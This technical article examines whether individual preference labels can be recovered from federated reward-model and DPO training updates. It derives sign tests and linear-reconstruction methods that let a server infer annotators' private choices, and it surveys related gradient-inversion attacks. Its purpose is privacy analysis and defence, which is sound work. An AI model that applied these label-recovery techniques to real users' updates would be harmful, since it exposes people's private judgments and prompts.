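# Can individual preference judgments be recovered from reward model training updates?

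## How reward models are trained on comparisons held by many people

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on people's choices between two responses, then use its scores to steer a chatbot toward answers that people like. The choices can be private, so researchers have built systems that leave them on people's own devices and send a server only the changes that training makes to the model. If a change comes from one choice between two known responses, someone who receives it can work out which response the person chose. Combining many choices into one change makes this inference less certain. Adding random noise can limit it further, but makes the reward model somewhat less accurate.

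Each training example is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a one-bit label that records which response a person, called the annotator, preferred. The annotator may be a paid rater or an ordinary user who tapped one of two answers. Developers collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

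In ordinary RLHF, the developer stores the comparisons on its own servers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, write that these comparisons commonly come from teams of labelers or from ChatGPT used in their place. They argue that both sources may fail to match what real users want, and that most users would refuse to share their prompts and choices. They propose federated learning, in which each annotator's device (the client) trains a copy of the model on its own comparisons and a central server combines the results. After local training, each client sends the server an update, which is either a gradient or changed weights.

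A company that collects preference labels centrally already has them, so whether they can be recovered from training updates matters only when labels are supposed to stay with the client. Under central collection, a related concern is what outsiders could learn about the labels from the finished model if the company releases it.

### From a choice to a gradient

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score that the model gives response a to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

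P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The formula also allows for people picking the lower-scored response some of the time, so one label is weak evidence about a person's settled taste.

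Training turns this probability into a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, write it in terms of the margin m, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one:

loss = −log σ(m).

The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero. When the margin is three, the loss is 0.05 if the preferred response has the higher score and 3.05 if it has the lower one. The label affects the loss only by determining which response's score is subtracted from the other's.

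To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step size called the learning rate. The gradient is long even for a model that is small by current standards, such as the base model of 494 million parameters used in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

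Many systems train and send only a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. In an example from *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), the adapter has 12,288 parameters, while the full matrix has 589,824. This saves a good deal of bandwidth but does little to hide a preference label, because the label is only one bit and 12,288 numbers can easily encode it.

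Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It keeps the same loss and replaces the score with

β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model in training assigns to response y, π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that sets the scale. A response therefore scores well if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. The label has the same role as before, but the update now consists of changes to the chatbot itself.

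### Federated averaging

Nearly all federated preference training builds on one algorithm, federated averaging. Wu and colleagues set out a round of it roughly as follows:

1. The server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each client runs a fixed number of gradient steps on its own comparisons.
3. Each client returns its changed weights.
4. The server averages what comes back, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

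In the experiments, training ran for 500 rounds. Each round used five clients for a summarization task or ten for a question-answering task, and each client took 30 local steps.

The server has the weights it sent out, so when a client returns new weights, the server can compute the difference. With plain gradient descent, that difference is the sum of the local gradients times the learning rate, with the sign reversed. If the client takes a single step, a server that knows the learning rate can recover the exact gradient. Thirty steps make the gradients harder to recover, because each is computed at slightly different weights. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Jiang and Sarkar use, also make recovery harder, because they rescale every entry of the gradient before applying it.

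In the plain algorithm, the server receives each client's update separately before averaging them, so averaging alone does not protect privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of many updates to the server.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how much information in the separate updates may be lost when they are averaged. They simulated 40 clients in four equal groups with opposed tastes in style, so that different groups would label the same pair of responses in opposite ways. Federated averaging produced a shared reward model that picked the preferred response 50.40% of the time on average, about the same as guessing, with accuracy ranging from about 20% for one group to about 80% for another. After ten further training steps on each client's own data, accuracy reached 93.45%. Kim and colleagues argue that the clients agree on what distinguishes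 the two responses, so averaging reinforces that part of the updates, while their opposing judgments about which response is better cancel out. If they are right, averaging removes the private part of a comparison, but a server that sees each update separately receives that part first.

### What leaves the device in actual designs

Papers on federated preference training tend to make the same promise, that raw data stays local. What they send instead varies a great deal.

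FedBis is the simpler of two methods from Wu and colleagues. When a person queries a language model on their phone in daily use, the phone generates two responses and the person picks one. The phone, acting as a client, then trains a binary selector, a small language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B", and sends its weights to the server. The selector is not quite a reward model, because it doesn't score single responses, but it is trained on the same labels. The server generates response pairs, labels them with the selector, and runs DPO on them. This worked much better than federated DPO, in which clients run DPO on their own comparisons. With the Gemma-2B model, an automatic judge preferred FedBis summaries to human-written ones 86.69% of the time, compared with 49.03% for federated DPO.

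FedBiscuit, the second method, trains three or five selectors, each for a cluster of like-minded clients. To form the clusters, the server periodically sends every selector to every client, and each client sends back its average loss on each selector, computed on a small set of comparisons held out of training. These losses can reveal information about the labels, even though they are only three or five numbers compared with millions of weights, because each loss is computed directly from the labels and an average over a handful of comparisons depends heavily on each one. If the held-out set contained a single comparison and the server knew its text, the server could work out the label from the loss.

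In Koo and colleagues' method, each client sends the server selector weights and a 256-byte summary of its preferences, consisting of 32 means and 32 variances. The server groups clients by these summaries and passes the summaries on to the clients in the next round, which use them to steady their own training. By design, then, other participants receive a description of one person's preferences.

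*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps human feedback on the client, where it adjusts a local reward. The client then sends out its changes to the policy, the model that produces the behavior. Fan and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee, but suggest that users who need protection against "advanced inference attacks" could add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what others see. Jiang and Sarkar instead split the model. Each client uploads its changes to a shared base but never sends its LoRA adapter, which is meant to absorb what is specific to that client. Disagreement between the clients' base gradients fell from about 1,500 on their measure to between 150 and 200, though they note that part of the fall reflects general training progress. They split the model to help training converge, and the fall in disagreement doesn't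 measure how much an attacker could extract.

Two related designs treat a whole group as one client. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses Pew Research Center surveys in which each record gives the share of a group that favors an answer, and each group sends the weights of a model trained to predict those shares. A later system, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), exchanges no weights while the language model is trained. The server generates responses and sends them to the groups, and each group scores them with its own copy of the PluralLLM predictor and returns one reward per item. A group can be an entire country, as in the forerunner of APPA tested in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025). A group that large could leak a national opinion, but a leak from a group of five people would be more personal.

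*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes the smallest update. The server proposes a small random change to the model's parameters, each client asks a local panel of people whether the changed model behaves better, and the client sends back one bit with the majority's answer. That bit is a preference judgment, but the majority vote shields the individual panelist. With a panel of one person and a single question, the update would be that person's label.

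These are research prototypes. Wang and colleagues used robot simulations, Fan and colleagues used movie ratings and reviews, and most of the others divided public datasets among simulated clients. Kim and colleagues came closer to real use by including, alongside their synthetic clients, 34 clients that each corresponded to an actual annotator of Reddit summaries. Together, these 34 clients held about 144,500 comparisons.

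*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes the most similar method in a shipped product. Apple sends numerical representations of synthetic emails to devices whose owners have opted in. Each device finds the one closest to a sample of its owner's real emails and returns a deliberately noisy signal of which it was. This is structurally similar to choosing among candidates, but Apple uses it to learn what people write about, not to train a reward model. Federated learning in general has gone further, and Apple's account of its 2024 workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning refers to the technique's practical deployment.

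### Who could be looking, and for what

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyzes the data it receives. In FedBis, it can analyze every sampled client's selector weights in each round, along with the weights each client started from. In APPA, it can analyze a table of rewards for items whose text the server wrote.

A malicious server also alters what it sends out. It can set the weights so that the returned update is easier to interpret, or choose items whose answers will reveal more. Against APPA, choosing items takes no technical skill, because the server's operator can ask what they want to know and wait for the score.

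Someone who holds only the released weights sees the result of hundreds of rounds of averaging, but none of the separate updates. This is the only attacker who matters just as much when training is centralized. Fellow clients see more than this attacker but less than the server. A client that takes part in two consecutive rounds can subtract one shared model from the next to get the combined update of everyone who took part in the first round. If only two clients took part in that round, it can also subtract its own update to get the other person's.

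What these attackers might recover falls under four heads, and a system can protect one while exposing another.

- **The text.** In FedBis the prompts are things people asked their own phones, which may be more sensitive than any choice between answers.
- **Membership**, meaning whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose an attacker already has the text of a question about a medical condition. Learning that it sits in a particular client's data reveals who asked it.
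- **A personal trait**, such as a political leaning or a general taste for caution. This requires no single label. In Koo and colleagues' experiments half the clients held only comparisons about helpfulness and half only comparisons about harmlessness, and the 64-number summaries separated the two kinds clearly. Sorting clients this way is a regular step of their protocol, so the server needs no attack to do it.
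- **The label.** An attacker who knows the text lacks only one bit, and a coin toss supplies it correctly half the time. An ordinary reward model does better than a coin wherever people tend to agree. A recovered label therefore counts as a leak only so far as it beats the guess an attacker could have made without the update.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MoR, a system for training models that answer questions about images. In the February version, clients uploaded their entire reward models to a server that was assumed to be honest, and every client could download all of them. The May version assumes a malicious server. The reward models stay on the clients' devices, and the server receives only the scores it requests and updates to a router, a small network that decides which client should score which item.

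They ran two attacks on the new design. A membership test on the scores did no better than guessing (50%), with results between 48.7% and 51.4%. Gradient inversion, which searches for inputs that would have produced the observed update, rebuilt only poor images from the router updates. These results are reassuring about membership and images, but neither attack tested whether labels leak. The router updates could not have leaked a label because the router's loss treats the preferred and rejected responses alike, so swapping them leaves the update unchanged. But a server can learn which of two responses to the same prompt a client's reward model favors by sending both to that client and comparing the scores it returns.

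## How the gradient of one comparison reveals its label

Suppose a client takes one training step on a single comparison and sends the gradient to the server. A server that knows the prompt and both responses can work out the label with certainty, using about as much computation as the client's training step. The argument is simplest for a reward model in which only the last layer changes.

### A linear scoring head

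A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer, called the head, on top (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the features of that response. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. Suppose the language model stays frozen and the client trains only these weights.

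Let v be the difference between the two responses' features, and let s be the probability, according to the model, that the annotator prefers a:

v = features(a) − features(b), and s = σ( score(a) − score(b) ).

The score difference is the inner product of the weights and v, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The loss is −log s if the annotator preferred a, and −log(1 − s) if the annotator preferred b. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

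- gradient = −(1 − s) v, if the annotator preferred a
- gradient = +s v, if the annotator preferred b.

Since s lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gradient is a negative multiple of v if the annotator chose a and a positive multiple otherwise. The server can compute v from the text, so it can recover the choice from the sign of the gradient's inner product with v.

For example, suppose a has features (1, 0, 2), b has features (0, 1, 1), and the weights are (0.5, 0, 0.1). Then v = (1, −1, 1), and the scores are 0.7 and 0.1, so s = σ(0.6) ≈ 0.646.

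| | Annotator preferred a | Annotator preferred b |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Gradient | (−0.354, 0.354, −0.354) | (0.646, −0.646, 0.646) |
| Inner product with v | −1.06 | +1.94 |

The server can also recover the label without computing a gradient. It scores both responses with the model it sent out and the model it got back, then checks which response gained on the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step toward a changes the weights to about (0.535, −0.035, 0.135) and increases a's lead over b from 0.6 to 0.706, while a step toward b cuts the lead to 0.406. The server doesn't need to know the learning rate, because multiplying a step by any positive number doesn't change its direction.

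Training fewer weights does little to hide the label. *ENCORE* (2025) derives a gradient of the same form for a reward model that combines scores on separate safety rules, with one weight per rule. If a client trained only those weights, its gradient would still reveal the label unless the two responses had identical scores on every rule.

The size of the gradient also carries information. Its coefficient, 1 − s or s, is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. An annotator who disagrees with a confident model therefore sends a much larger gradient than one who agrees, about 20 times as large when the model scores one response three points above the other.

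The other factor is the distance between the two responses' features. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the length of the head's gradient is exactly the coefficient times this distance. They measured gradients on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs sorted by category. Pairs that test reasoning, which often differ by one logical error, had the smallest gradients on average. The responses in safety pairs were much farther apart. In one example, one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it. A choice between those two probably reveals more about a person than a choice between two versions of some code, and it also tends to produce a larger gradient.

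A weak gradient protects the label only if rounding or deliberately added noise is large enough to obscure the gradient's sign. To improve training on close pairs, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a positive number that is larger when the responses are more alike. This leaves the sign unchanged and makes the labels of close pairs harder to obscure.

### The preference axis

Most systems train more than the head. The formula still holds if v is redefined as the gradient of the score difference with respect to every trained parameter. This longer v depends on the model's current weights as well as the text, but the server sent out those weights, so it can compute v by running the same model on the same two responses. The same argument applies when the client trains only a LoRA adapter, in which case v has one entry per adapter parameter.

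Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, work this out for DPO. There the score is β times a log-probability ratio, and the frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient except through s. With

v = ∇ log π(a | x) − ∇ log π(b | x),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the two possible gradients are −β(1 − s)v and +βsv. Subtract one from the other and s drops out: flipping the label always moves the gradient by exactly βv, in one direction or the other. Jiang and colleagues call the line along v the preference axis. Everything that the label does to a gradient with billions of entries happens along this one line, and the text fixes the line without any reference to what the annotator chose. They stress that the result comes from the algebra of the loss and not from the architecture, so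 it holds for any language model.

At the first step of DPO, the model in training is identical to its frozen copy, so both responses have a score of zero and s is 0.5. The two possible gradients then have equal length and opposite directions, so the server can tell them apart only by direction. As training goes on, s moves away from 0.5 and the lengths also differ, which gives the server a second way to check its answer.

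Jiang and colleagues report that computing the gradient of one comparison takes over 100 gigabytes of memory for a model of more than 30 billion parameters. A server can instead check which response became more likely relative to the other after the client's step, which takes less computation. In a nonlinear model this check is only approximate, but the approximation is good when the step is small.

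Other details of real training make the match less exact but don't remove it. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, dropout randomly switches off 5% of the adapter's inputs during training, so the client computes its gradient on a slightly different network from the one the server would run. Both of the server's candidates are therefore slightly wrong, but they still point in opposite directions, and the server only has to find which is closer to the client's gradient. On the first step from a fresh start, AdamW rescales the gradient's entries but keeps their signs, so the inner product with v keeps its sign too. Labels are harder to recover from updates that mix many comparisons or many local steps.

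The label can also leak before DPO begins. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. A server that has the text can compute the gradients for imitating a and for imitating b, then compare each with the gradient it received. The difference between the gradients for a and b is again v, up to its sign. Jiang and colleagues therefore regard this warm-up as a privacy violation and replace it with one that imitates both responses equally, so it doesn't need the label.

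Their analysis relies on the exact form of the DPO loss, and they say it doesn't directly extend to variants such as KTO, IPO and SimPO. The sign test, however, works for any loss that depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores and keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows.

### Selectors that answer "A" or "B"

The binary selector in Wu and colleagues' FedBis is an ordinary classifier, with one output for "A" and one for "B". An older attack on classifiers requires no knowledge of the input.

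*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) recovers an example's label from the gradient of a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient of each row is the same list of features multiplied by a single number. That number is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the model gave that class. Only the correct class gets a negative number, so its row's gradient points in the opposite direction from the others. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets with 10, 100 and 5,749 classes, running each experiment 1,000 times, and recovered the label every time. An earlier attack, which searched for the image and label together, recovered between 79.1% and 89.9% of the labels.

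The rule needs a separate gradient for each example, but researchers still use methods derived from it on small batches. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies one such method to a client's update computed from five sketches of different things and recovers four of the five labels.

The rule can't identify the correct answer when there are only two classes. The two probabilities add up to one, so the rows for "A" and "B" receive the same features multiplied by equal and opposite numbers, and they point in opposite directions whichever answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues have a second test, which picks the row with negative entries, but it works only if the features are never negative. The final features of a language model generally include both positive and negative values.

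The server therefore needs more information. If the last layer also adds a constant to each output, the gradient with respect to that constant is p − 1 or p, and its sign reveals the label. Without that constant, a rough estimate of the features might be enough. Wu and colleagues wrap every comparison in the same instructions, which end with a request for the choice, so the features at that point may be similar across comparisons.

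Even a successful attack of this kind would return only "A" or "B". To keep the selector from favoring a position, Wu and colleagues train on every comparison twice, once with the preferred response first and once with it second, so each client's data contain equal numbers of the two labels. *EC-LDA* (2025) describes later attacks that recover how many examples carry each label. Against FedBis, these attacks would recover an even split, which the server already knows.

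A server that has the text can recover the label without using the output rows. With two classes, cross-entropy is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the gap between the outputs for "A" and "B". If the annotator had chosen differently, the labels on both copies of the comparison would flip, and their combined gradient would shift by an amount that depends only on the text and the current weights. The server can therefore compute the gradient for each possible choice and check which one matches the gradient it received. This works even if the adapter leaves the last layer frozen, so that the update contains no output rows.

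### What the gradient shows without the text

A reward model gives a single score, so its head has one row of weights and no other row to compare it with. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) shows that the sign of the gradient alone reveals the label in a classifier with one output if the inputs to the last layer are all positive. In a reward model, the corresponding input is the difference between two lists of features, which usually has mixed signs even if no feature is negative. In the worked example, the gradient contains both positive and negative entries whichever response the annotator chose. A constant in the head doesn't help the attacker either, because the head adds it to both scores, so it cancels and its gradient is always zero.

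There is a more basic reason why the server can't recover the label. Swapping the two responses and flipping the label leaves both the annotator's preference and the gradient unchanged. The label "the first one" depends on the order in which the phone stored the pair, so until the server knows what the first response was, it can't learn anything about the annotator from the label.

The gradient reveals the direction of the preference, because the negative gradient points from the rejected response's features toward the preferred response's. In the example, a server operator who had never seen the text could tell that this person chose the response with more of the first and third features and less of the second. If the operator knew from other data that the first feature tracks bluntness, they would also learn something about the person's taste for bluntness.

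That direction is far from enough to reconstruct the responses. A pair with features (3, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2) has the same difference as the pair in the example, so it would produce the same gradient. Zhu and Blaschko found a related ambiguity in image classifiers, where a fainter copy of an image can give the same gradient as the original. They call such inputs twin data. However, gradients from the deeper layers of a network reveal much more about the input. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reconstructs training text from them, even when clients send only adapter gradients. When the reconstruction succeeds, the server can then apply the sign test.

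### When the server has the text

Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the prompt and both responses. They argue this is realistic because prompts usually come from public sources and a language model writes the responses. In OpenAI's summarization data, for instance, the prompts are public Reddit posts and the candidate summaries come from a model, so only each annotator's choice of summary remains private. The assumption fits any system in which the server generates the responses and sends them to clients to judge.

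In some systems, the update identifies the items compared. *FedeRank* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2020) presents a federated recommender for music, books and films that uses the same pairwise loss to train the model to score items a user has consumed above items the user hasn't. The shared model has a separate row for every item in the catalog, so the rows that change show which two items the client compared. For each pair, the two rows change by equal amounts in opposite directions. Anelli and colleagues recognized that this would let the server separate the consumed items from the others. They therefore let users withhold a share of the updates for consumed items, and they note that federated learning offers no formal privacy guarantee without further protection.

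A server may be able to recover the label without knowing exactly which text a client judged, as long as the comparison is on a list of candidates it has. Suppose it sent out a thousand pairs of responses and doesn't know which pair the client judged. It can compute v for each pair and look for the v that lines up with the gradient. In a model with millions of trained parameters, the values of v for two different pairs are very unlikely to line up by accident, so a close match would identify both the comparison and its label.

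In FedBis, by contrast, prompts are private, and the question and both responses stay on the phone. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of how much such a question can contain. An imagined user, a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years earlier, asks about switching from a named drug to another type of drug. The message doesn't include a name, but the details together might be enough to identify the person.

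Cho and Sun conclude that protecting only the label suits paid annotators, who judge text that other people or models wrote. Users who supply their own prompts need protection for the whole comparison. Keeping the prompt on the phone provides some of that protection, and it also leaves the server without the text it needs for the sign test. Wu and colleagues accept in an appendix that even then a server might infer a client's preferences from its local selector, and they suggest secure aggregation as a remedy.

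## Separating many comparisons mixed into one update

A client usually computes gradients for a batch of comparisons and sends their sum or average, and secure aggregation then adds up the updates of many clients. The server therefore receives a single list of numbers that combines many comparisons. This makes the sign test unreliable, but a server that knows the text can often still recover every label.

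In the worked example, v = (1, −1, 1) and s ≈ 0.65. Suppose the client also trains on a second comparison, with v = (2, −1, 1) and s ≈ 0.75. The annotator prefers b in the first comparison and a in the second, so the gradients are (0.65, −0.65, 0.65) and (−0.50, 0.25, −0.25). The client sends their sum, (0.15, −0.40, 0.40). Its inner product with each v is positive, so the sign test gives b for both comparisons. The test gets the second one wrong because the two v vectors are similar and the first comparison has the larger gradient.

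The server does better by treating the comparisons together. It multiplies each v by its s, adds the results to get (2.15, −1.40, 1.40), and subtracts the sum it received. This leaves (2, −1, 1), which is the v of the new comparison. Choosing b both times would have left zeros, choosing a both times would have left (3, −2, 2), and choosing a only in the original comparison would have left (1, −1, 1). The server can therefore infer that the annotator chose a in the new comparison and b in the original.

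### Solving for the labels

The same subtraction works for any number of comparisons. Number them from 1 to m, and let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator preferred a in comparison i and 0 if the annotator preferred b. The gradient of comparison i is then (sᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ. Adding up all m gradients and rearranging gives

Σ yᵢvᵢ = Σ sᵢvᵢ − (sum of the gradients).

The server can compute everything on the right side. The left side is the sum of the v vectors for the comparisons in which the annotator chose a. This gives one linear equation for each trained weight, with the labels as the only unknowns. For DPO, the server first divides the received sum by the constant β.

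This is a derivation from the loss function and not an experimental result. It rests on four assumptions:

- The server knows the prompt and both responses of every comparison in the batch, as well as the weights the client started from.
- The client takes one step of plain gradient descent.
- The server can work out the exact sum of the gradients. This requires the batch size if the client sends an average, and the learning rate if it sends changed weights.
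- The v vectors are linearly independent, which means that no v equals a sum of multiples of the others.

The idea behind it is older than federated learning. In *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012) consider an attacker who knows everything about each person in a database except one yes-or-no fact, such as whether they have a disease. They show that any published sum over the records gives a linear equation in the unknown facts, however complicated the formula inside the sum. This is because each record can contribute only two possible values, so its contribution equals its value when the unknown bit is 0, plus the bit times the difference between the two values. In preference training, the unknown bit is the label, and the difference lies along the preference axis.

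If a client trains a head with 2,048 features on 10 comparisons, the server has 2,048 equations for 10 unknown labels. Instead of solving them, it could try all 1,024 possible sets of labels. With 1,000 comparisons there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets, far too many to try, but the server still has more equations than unknowns, and an ordinary laptop can solve them in about a second.

The guarantee holds only up to 2,048 comparisons, because more than 2,048 v vectors with 2,048 entries each can't be linearly independent. Beyond that, the true labels may still be the only combination of zeros and ones that fits, but finding them requires a much harder search.

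A client that trains more of the model gives the server more equations. For a model of 494 million parameters, storing the v vectors of 1,000 comparisons would take about two terabytes, but the server can keep just a few thousand entries of each vector.

### What makes the labels harder to separate

If a batch contains the same pair of responses twice, the two v vectors are identical and the server can determine only how many times the annotator chose a. A count of zero or two still reveals both labels, but a count of one shows only that the annotator was inconsistent, not which time they chose a. Near-duplicates cause the same difficulty when the sum contains small errors, because those errors can hide the slight difference between the v vectors that the server needs to tell the labels apart.

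Dependence also arises when an annotator compares three responses to one prompt in all three pairings. For a head on frozen features, the v for a and c is the sum of the v for a and b and the v for b and c. An annotator who ranks the three responses consistently still reveals all three labels, because only two of the eight possible sets of labels give the same total, and both are circular: a over b, b over c and c over a, or the reverse.

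Errors in the sum matter more when the v vectors are close to dependent. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues analyze an attacker who estimates the labels by least squares and rounds each estimate to 0 or 1. The number of wrong labels is at most 4d(e/q)², where d is the number of equations, e is the largest error in any of them, and q is the smallest singular value of the matrix of v vectors. q is small when some combination of the v vectors nearly cancels out, and one pair of near-duplicates is enough to cause this.

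The table covers an idealized case in which the features behave like independent random numbers and the model starts out undecided, with s near 0.5. It shows how much random noise someone would have to add to each entry of the sum before the server got 16% of the labels wrong.

| | 10 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Possible sets of labels | 1,024 | about 10³⁰¹ |
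| Noise needed, relative to a typical entry of the sum | about 14 times as large | about as large |

Rounding the sum to a common 16-bit format changes each entry by less than half a percent, so rounding alone would not hide the labels here. But a real language model's features are correlated, which makes the smallest singular value smaller and the labels easier to hide.

Taking several local steps is a weak defense when the client trains only the head. The features stay fixed, so under plain gradient descent each comparison always moves the weights by a positive multiple of v if the annotator chose a, and by a negative multiple if they chose b. Only the size of the multiple changes from step to step. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of the v vectors, and the sign of each coefficient gives the label. If the v vectors are linearly independent, the server can solve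 for these coefficients without knowing the learning rate or the order in which the client used its comparisons.

When the client also trains deeper layers, v changes as the weights change, so the method becomes approximate. It should still work if the steps are small. For longer training, the server can guess a set of labels, simulate the client's whole training run, and adjust the guess until the simulated update matches the real one.

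Adaptive optimizers make the labels harder to recover. On the first step from a fresh start, AdamW preserves little more than the sign of each gradient entry, so the server gets 2,048 signs instead of 2,048 exact values. With 10 comparisons, it can still simulate all 1,024 sets of labels and check which one reproduces the signs. With 1,000 comparisons, there are too many sets to try them all, so it has to rely on a search that isn't guaranteed to succeed.

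The number of entries the client sends also matters, because each one gives the server one equation for the labels. The 12,288-parameter adapter in Jiang and Sarkar's example could in principle provide enough equations to separate thousands of labels. In standard LoRA, one of the two matrices starts at zero, so only that matrix gets a nonzero gradient on the first step, which leaves 6,144 equations. A client that trains only ten weights gives the server ten equations, which generally can't determine 1,000 labels.

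Similarly, a client that compresses its update by sending only the largest 1% of a 2,048-entry gradient gives the server about 20 exact equations, enough to recover 10 labels but not 1,000. Encrypting part of the gradient may also fail to protect the labels, since the unencrypted part may contain enough equations by itself. *GDBR* (2024) describes an attack on classifiers that estimates the labels in a batch when the client encrypts part of the gradient, although this relies on the items in the batch having similar features and predictions.

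Finally, the server may not know which comparisons the client used. If it has a list of candidates, it can include them all in the system and solve for each one's coefficient. An unused comparison gets a coefficient of zero, so the solution reveals which comparisons the client used and how they were labeled. With a 2,048-feature head, this works for up to 2,048 candidates under the same assumptions. It can also work for a longer list if the client used only a few of the candidates. A server with no candidate texts can't set up the equations.

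### Experiments on batches in classifiers

Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to test attacks that recover labels from batches. In these classifiers, a label names what is in the picture. Most of these attacks recover how many items carry each label, but not which label belongs to which item.

In the last layer, the gradient for the constant added to one class's output, averaged over a batch, equals the average probability the model gave that class minus the share of items that belong to it. For a single item, this gradient is negative only for the correct class. In a batch, as *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) points out, it may not be negative even for a class that is present, because the average probability can exceed the share. An attacker who knew the average probabilities could compute how many items belong to each class, but the probabilities depend on images the attacker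 hasn't seen. In the *Federated Art Chase* experiment with five sketches, the rule missed the label "line", whose gradient was close to zero, and instead picked "sun", whose gradient was also near zero.

In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, Chen and Vikalo (2024) estimate the missing probabilities from a small set of labeled images the server already has. They assume an honest-but-curious server that knows the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local epochs (passes through the data). The server finds the counts that best fit the change in the constants. When the client trains for several epochs, the server guesses the counts, simulates how the model's outputs would drift, compares the result with the returned model, and corrects the guess.

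They tested batches of 32 to 256 images from four datasets with between 10 and 200 classes:

| Condition | Labels recovered |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one local epoch | at least 99.6% |
| Untrained model, ten local epochs | at least 90% |
| Ten local epochs with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps | 88% to 99% |
| Model already 80% accurate, ten local epochs | about 80% |

The attack weakens as the model improves because a better model makes smaller errors and so produces smaller gradients. The attack needs little outside data. Cutting the server's own images from 100 per class to 5 lowered recovery by at most 3.1 percentage points.

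These results show that an update still contains much label information after ten epochs of local training. They don't transfer directly to reward models, where the order of the two responses is arbitrary and the head has no separate output for each label.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers each image together with its label. It applies to classifiers whose first layer connects every input to every neuron and in which a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing one part of that neuron's gradient by another gives the exact image. The server then tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the gradient. It subtracts that image's contribution from the total gradient, which can leave another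 neuron with only one image, and repeats the process.

With an honest-but-curious server and an untrained network, the attack recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128, and 17.5% in batches of 256. On handwritten digits, it recovered 48.4% in batches of 64 and 1.7% in batches of 128. A malicious server that adjusted the first layer in advance recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the datasets. Every recovered image came with its correct label. The attack needs the gradient of a single step, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave updates that combine several local steps to future work. In preference training, a server that already has the text does not need to find the items, which is the difficult part.

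### RAIFLE, the closest tested case

The tested system that most resembles federated preference training comes from search and recommendation. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) studies services in which the server chooses the items and users react to them, for example by clicking on search results, playing games or voting on pictures. The user's device trains a ranking model on these reactions and sends the update to the server. The server already knows the items, so only the reactions are private, just as only the label is private when a server sends out pairs of responses for judgment.

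The attack works by simulated training:

1. The server starts with random guesses about which items the user clicked.
2. It trains its own copy of the model on the known items and the guessed clicks.
3. It measures the distance between the simulated update and the real one.
4. It adjusts the guesses to reduce that distance, then trains again.

The server treats a click as a number that can take any value between "no" and "yes", so that small adjustments are possible. It modifies its own copy of the training program to allow this, but the user's program doesn't change.

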